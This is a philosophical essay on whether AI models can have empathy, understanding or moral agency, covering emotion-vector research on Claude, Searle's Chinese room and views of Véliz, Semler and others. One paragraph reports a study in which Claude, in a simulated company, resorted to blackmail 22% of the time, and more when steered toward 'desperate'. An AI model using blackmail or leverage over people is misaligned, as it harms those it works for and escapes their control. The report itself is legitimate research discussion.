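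These ratings measure how writing comes across to readers. They cannot show whether anything understood or cared about the patient, since a printed sympathy card might score higher than a clumsy note from a friend. They also don't test the benefits that Montemayor and colleagues attribute to clinical empathy, because all the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review were observers, and Ruben and colleagues' participants only imagined being patients. Care in Uncertainty's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* calls for research on what happens to actual patients, including missed diagnoses and long-term effects on their relationships with doctors. For example, researchers could randomly assign patients to honestly labelled messages from a nurse or a chatbot, and count how many are still taking their tablets three months later.

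### Emotion vectors

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model when it writes a sympathetic reply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. While the model processed the stories about, say, fear, they recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They averaged these and subtracted the average for all the emotions. After some cleaning, this gave them a list of numbers called an emotion vector. They could then tell when the model was representing fear in other texts by checking how closely its activations matched the vector.

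The vectors respond to the meaning of a message as well as its words. In one test, a user says he feels great because Tylenol (paracetamol) has stopped his pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The model also represented the user's emotions separately from those suited to its own reply.

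The vectors also affect behaviour. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Claude was more likely to choose an activity when they applied the "blissful" vector to it, and less likely when they applied "hostile". In a simulated company where Claude could use blackmail, it normally did so 22% of the time. This rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse.

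Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they do not imply any subjective experience. They compare the model to an author writing about a character. An author has to represent a character's terror to write what he does next, but she need not be terrified herself. The effects of steering are compatible with this explanation, because changing the author's idea of what the character feels would also change the story.

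Small models have emotion vectors too. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) examined nine, and steering changed the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million weights. If a steerable emotion vector proved that a model has feelings, then models this small, which can barely hold a conversation, would have feelings too.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. When a person is afraid, her attention narrows, her decisions speed up and she prepares to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Claude's vectors change what it writes, but Goldenberg and Gross see no such reorganisation of its processing and conclude that it has learned to represent concepts of emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional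 state in the model's activations and found no convincing sign of one, though they suggest that the model could track how a character feels by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

Goldenberg and Gross also object that a human emotion has no single pattern in the brain, while each of Claude's vectors is consistent. This is open to question because the vectors are averages over 1,200 stories, and averaging hides variation. And although a model produces each word by fixed steps, the weight it gives to each earlier word varies, so researchers could test whether strengthening the "afraid" vector makes it give more weight to the threatening parts of a message. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes a different requirement, that the states reflect the system's own history and circumstances and not just the ideas about emotion in human writing.

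These experiments bear more directly on the argument from attunement, which does not require the clinician to have any special experience. The "terrified" vector's response to the overdose is a small example of something like emotion picking out what matters in a patient's message. But in one test, the "loving" vector rose just before Claude replied in all eight conversations, whether the user had lost his job or learned that 3,000-year-old honey is still edible. That looks more like a habitual bedside manner than attunement to a particular person.

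Better experiments might show that a model's emotion vectors do everything Goldenberg and Gross require of emotions. They would then be willing to say that the model has emotions, because they do not require conscious feeling. But affective empathy requires a shared feeling. Testing what a state does cannot show whether the system feels anything, unless one assumes that any state with the right effects is felt.

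## Does following symbols amount to understanding moral reasons?

A program that advises on Mrs Adams's tablets may not need to feel anything, since a tired nurse can also work out what to do without feeling much. But the nurse understands that a stroke would be terrible for Mrs Adams, and it is less clear that a program could. John Searle argued that no machine can understand anything merely by running a program. If he was right, a program could give the correct verdict in every moral case without understanding any of them.

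### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in response to some researchers' claim that programs from Yale literally understood the short stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program can answer that he did not, although the story never says so.

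Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out when other symbols come in, and he identifies them all only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the ones he passes out are answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

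The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a more general argument that he gave in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds.

The room is meant to support premise 3. The proof about the fever rule also supports it somewhat, because the symbols alone don't determine whether they are about patients or numbers.

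*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) mentions a moral version of the Chinese room, in which the man inside responds to moral reasons without understanding them. Suppose Mrs Adams's case arrives in Chinese. The man follows his rules and sends out a reply in Chinese saying that her doctor ought to know about the tablets because she could have a stroke. The verdict and the justification are both good, and a nurse who reads Chinese can act on them, but the man does not know that anyone is ill.

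Searle's argument is therefore that a good performance does not show that the machine understands why Mrs Adams's safety matters. He regarded brains as machines that think, and allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain might think too.

### Who would do the understanding?

The most common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, his notes and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work entirely in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still would not know which symbol means "hamburger".

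Some critics think Searle would then have two minds in one head. The philosopher David Cole points out that people outside could ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, because he doesn't know that anyone has asked him anything. If someone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his ignorance doesn't prove that nobody understands them. This is a fair objection to the inference, but it doesn't show that a second mind exists, and Searle complains that defenders of the systems reply just assume one does.

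In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. None of the students understood the sentence. The stadium as a whole may still have understood it, since a person can understand English even though no single neuron does.

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle answered that the man in the room would receive the camera's signals as more meaningless symbols, and could move the robot's arm without knowing that it had one. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, and that another kind might work.

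In the encyclopedia entry's thought experiment, a giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside following his rules. Searle is not guilty of homicide, because he is not the agent who did the killing. So examining the part that carries out a machine's instructions does not settle whether the machine is a moral agent. But the robot might also be just a dangerous machine, with no agent in it.

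Other critics reject premise 1, because a computer running a program is a physical object and not just a set of rules. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic and syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, so following a recipe cannot produce a crumbly cake. Searle could answer that a cake also needs the right ingredients, and he thinks minds similarly need the right materials. A man could run the program by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and Searle finds it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. Chess, however, is the same game whether the pieces are ivory or plastic. Much of the dispute is about whether understanding depends on its material, as a cake does, or not, as with chess, and the Chinese room thought experiment does not settle this question.

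### Is there only syntax inside?

According to Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, large language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room argument. Their fluency alone cannot do so, because Searle already assumed that the room's answers were perfect. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people accept that these models can pass for human in conversation but still deny that they are intelligent. Asking the models does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT first said it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it.

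Evidence from inside the models is more relevant. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could work out the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to change the colour of a piece, the network's predictions changed to match the new position. In a similar finding on a subject closer to ethics, the "terrified" vector in Claude became more active as the dose of Tylenol in a message rose.

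A follower of Searle would reply that a man could do all this arithmetic by hand without learning that it was about a board game. The internal board would be more symbols to him. The researchers would supply its meaning, as a logician supplies an interpretation for a formula. Searle says that people could treat even the stomach's workings as information processing.

But Li and colleagues could not have interpreted the activations in any way they liked, because if they had matched them to the wrong squares, their predictions about the effect of each alteration would have failed. This weakens Searle's claim that any meaning in a computer is solely in the minds of its programmers and users, but it doesn't prove that the network understands Othello. A tree's rings accurately record its age, and trees understand nothing. Unlike a tree, the network uses its record to choose moves, and it makes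 mistakes when the record is wrong. Some philosophers think this is enough for a state to have a meaning. Searle would disagree, because he thought meaning was subjective and connected with consciousness.

Moral cases are also harder than Othello because a patient's message doesn't determine her condition the way a list of moves determines the position on the board. Claude's vector responded to a number in a message, and the model learned about overdoses from what people have written about them. Most people learn about strokes from other people's words too, but they can connect those words with illnesses they have seen or had.

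### Doing right for no reason

Even a machine that understood its verdicts might not act for moral reasons. Several philosophers have given arguments of roughly this form:

1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons takes something besides reaching the right verdict.
3. Machines lack it.
4. So machines are not moral agents.

They disagree about what machines lack. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who also argue that moral judgement cannot be codified, think machines lack certain states of mind. A soldier may hold his fire because he wants to spare civilians and believes that firing would kill them, or because he takes the danger to them as a reason not to fire. Purves and his colleagues deny that a machine can have beliefs, desires or attitudes of this kind, so they conclude that it can do the right thing but not for the right reasons.

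Purves and his colleagues use two imaginary soldiers to explain why this matters. One is a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. The other is a sociopath who doesn't count harm to others as a reason against an action. Both obey the rules of war. Purves and his colleagues think that there is a strong reason not to send either man to fight, and that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath. They accept that other considerations could outweigh this reason, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

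Philosophical Disquisitions describes a view on which a machine could get the facts right, carry out its decisions perfectly and still make moral mistakes, because moral reasons would not guide it. Calling this a mistake is odd if the machine chooses the same targets a good soldier would.

The comparison with the sociopath is also questionable. A sociopath has beliefs and desires, and other people's suffering ought to affect them but does not. A machine without beliefs or desires is more like a cruise missile. We don't expect a missile to act for good reasons, so we ask about the reasons of the people who fired it. Purves and his colleagues would answer that a missile does not choose whom to kill. But it is unclear in what sense a machine without mental states chooses either. The more firmly we deny that the machine has a mind, the more natural it is to judge the officer who sent it and the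 company that built it.

### A stake, a feeling or a life

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, distinguishes reckoning from judgement in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning is calculation with representations, and computers are very good at it. Judgement is deliberation by someone who is committed to being right about the world itself and takes responsibility for acting on the result.

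Suppose the hospital's records give Mrs Adams's weight as 7 kg instead of 70 kg. A system that only reckons may calculate a dose for that weight. A nurse who judges is concerned with Mrs Adams and treats the record as evidence about her, so she sees that it is wrong. A programmer could add a check for impossible weights, and a language model would probably notice the error without one, so noticing it is not a sufficient test of judgement. Smith thinks judgement also requires a stake in the world, so that it matters to the system whether it is right. He mainly criticises the systems people have built so far and does not claim to have proved that no machine could ever judge.

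It is unclear what kind of stake would be enough. Engineers could build a robot that has to keep its batteries charged to survive, but its stake would be in its batteries, not in Mrs Adams. A nurse may lose nothing herself if Mrs Adams has a stroke, but she has a stake in the outcome because she cares about her patient. What Smith requires therefore seems close to empathic concern.

Carissa Véliz argues that machines cannot act for moral reasons because they lack sentience. In a 2021 paper she calls algorithms moral zombies, after the imaginary beings who behave just like people but have no experiences. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing from experience what pain is. She also argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. In her view, an algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps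 with numbers for their importance. She thinks some sense of what pleasure and pain are is enough, and doesn't require experience of every kind of suffering.

Robert Sparrow thinks that a machine can only imitate ethics, because it has no life to give its moral advice authority. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that a moral problem belongs to the particular person who faces it. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to give up her job to look after her mother. She can ask for advice, but she cannot hand the decision to an expert as she might hand over her tax return. The force of the advice also depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. "You'll regret it if you leave her alone" means more from a man who left his own mother alone than from a boy of sixteen.

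He is right about some advice, particularly when the adviser asks to be trusted and gives no further reason. But people also find good reasons in anonymous letters and in novels by authors they know nothing about. If a program reminds the daughter that her mother values her independence, she can check whether this is true and decide how much it matters. The decision belongs to her, so neither a machine nor a wise stranger can make it for her. Since this applies to the stranger too, it does not show that a machine could never face a moral problem of its own.

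### Agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the idea that a moral agent has to act for moral reasons. In a 2004 paper they define an agent by three features, none of which requires a mind:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its own state without an immediate prompt from outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, as happens when a system learns.

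Whether something has these features depends on what an observer takes into account. A program may seem adaptable to a patient who sees only its messages, but not to a programmer who sees that fixed rules produce them all. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A check-in system that contacted patients on its own initiative and learned from their replies could therefore be a moral agent.

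Floridi and Sanders call such agents accountable but not responsible. By "accountable" they mean that the agent is a source of good or evil. This is much less than answerability, which requires that the agent can explain itself to someone. They suggest that people could censure an artificial agent by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

This lets investigators say that a system did something bad even if nobody who built or used it meant any harm. But Véliz could accept this and still deny that machines are moral agents in her sense. Moor's term "ethical impact agent" already covers such machines. Semler regards this kind of account as highly revisionary and tries to show that a machine without consciousness could meet the usual, stricter standard.

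### A robot that understands but does not feel

Semler defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She imagines philosophers and engineers who can build any ability into a robot except consciousness, so there is nothing it is like to be the robot. She argues that the robot could still have four capacities that moral agency requires.

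A machine could act intentionally without feeling anything. On the standard theory, an action is intentional if it has the right causal connection to states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and people can have these states without feeling anything. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and a teacher can want a marker for writing on the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting.

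On Semler's view, a robot could have moral concepts, because having a concept is being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. The concept of pain is a hard case, because the robot would not know what pain feels like. But it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing pain is bad. Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman who can identify colours with a device but cannot grasp why some of them are calming. Semler answers that the woman could learn that blue calms people and study what happens in their brains, and that it would be too strict to say she has no concept of colour.

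A robot that follows symbols could respond to moral reasons. This means noticing the morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and deciding differently when the reasons differ. Suppose a man's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He can notice the bystander, count the injury against taking that route, and go another way. A robot could do the same even if it recognised injuries from a description and felt no sympathy.

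Finally, it could understand morality. Semler describes this understanding with a list of abilities adapted from the philosopher Alison Hills, including following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in similar cases. For example, an adviser who understands why a nurse should try again when a neighbour has misled Mrs Adams about warfarin will see that the same is true if a website has misled her.

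These standards are demanding, and Semler does not claim that any existing system meets them. A language model whose verdict changes when the label "Case 1" is replaced with "(A)" is not responding to moral reasons in that instance. But engineers might fix this without making the model conscious.

The most serious objection Semler considers is Véliz's claim that understanding moral reasons requires some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler replies that people understand wrongs they have never suffered. Ordinary sadness does not teach anyone what depression is like, and people know why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they cannot imagine its suffering. So personal experience does not seem to explain their understanding.

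Semler acknowledges that this reply has a weakness, since everyone in her examples feels something. A man born unable to feel pain can understand why torture is wrong, but he has probably been lonely or afraid. Semler wants her critics to explain why a little experience would make such a difference. They could answer that people learn from their own bad experiences what it is for anything to be bad for someone, and work out the rest by analogy. This is a plausible account of how people learn, but it does not show that a robot could not learn in another way.

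Another objection is that a robot without feelings would have no motive to do what is right. Semler points out that people sometimes do the right thing regardless of how it makes them feel. Her robot could want others to be well off, and might have fewer selfish desires than people because it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

Her argument here depends on theories that Searle would reject, which define beliefs and desires by what they represent, what they do or how they explain behaviour. If Searle is right that meaning depends on consciousness, the robot has no real beliefs or desires, so it cannot act intentionally in the required sense and lacks the other three capacities too. Véliz can accept that the robot has beliefs and still say it values nothing, but a follower of Searle would deny that it has beliefs.

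Semler also admits that her account will not convince people who, like Strawson, think that responsibility depends on feelings. In her example, a zombie hurts someone, explains why this was wrong, and offers compensation. She doesn't see what else it needs to be morally responsible, though the victim might say that it needs to feel remorse.

Her robot does need what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, which means that information is available for use in reasoning, memory and other tasks, whether or not anything is felt. Researchers could look for this in a language model by searching for representations that the model can both put into words and use in unrelated tasks. If altering one of these changed both the model's stated reason and its verdict, that would be good evidence that the reason had affected the verdict. Véliz could accept this and still say that the model values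 nothing. A follower of Searle would say that a man in a room could do the same calculations by hand.
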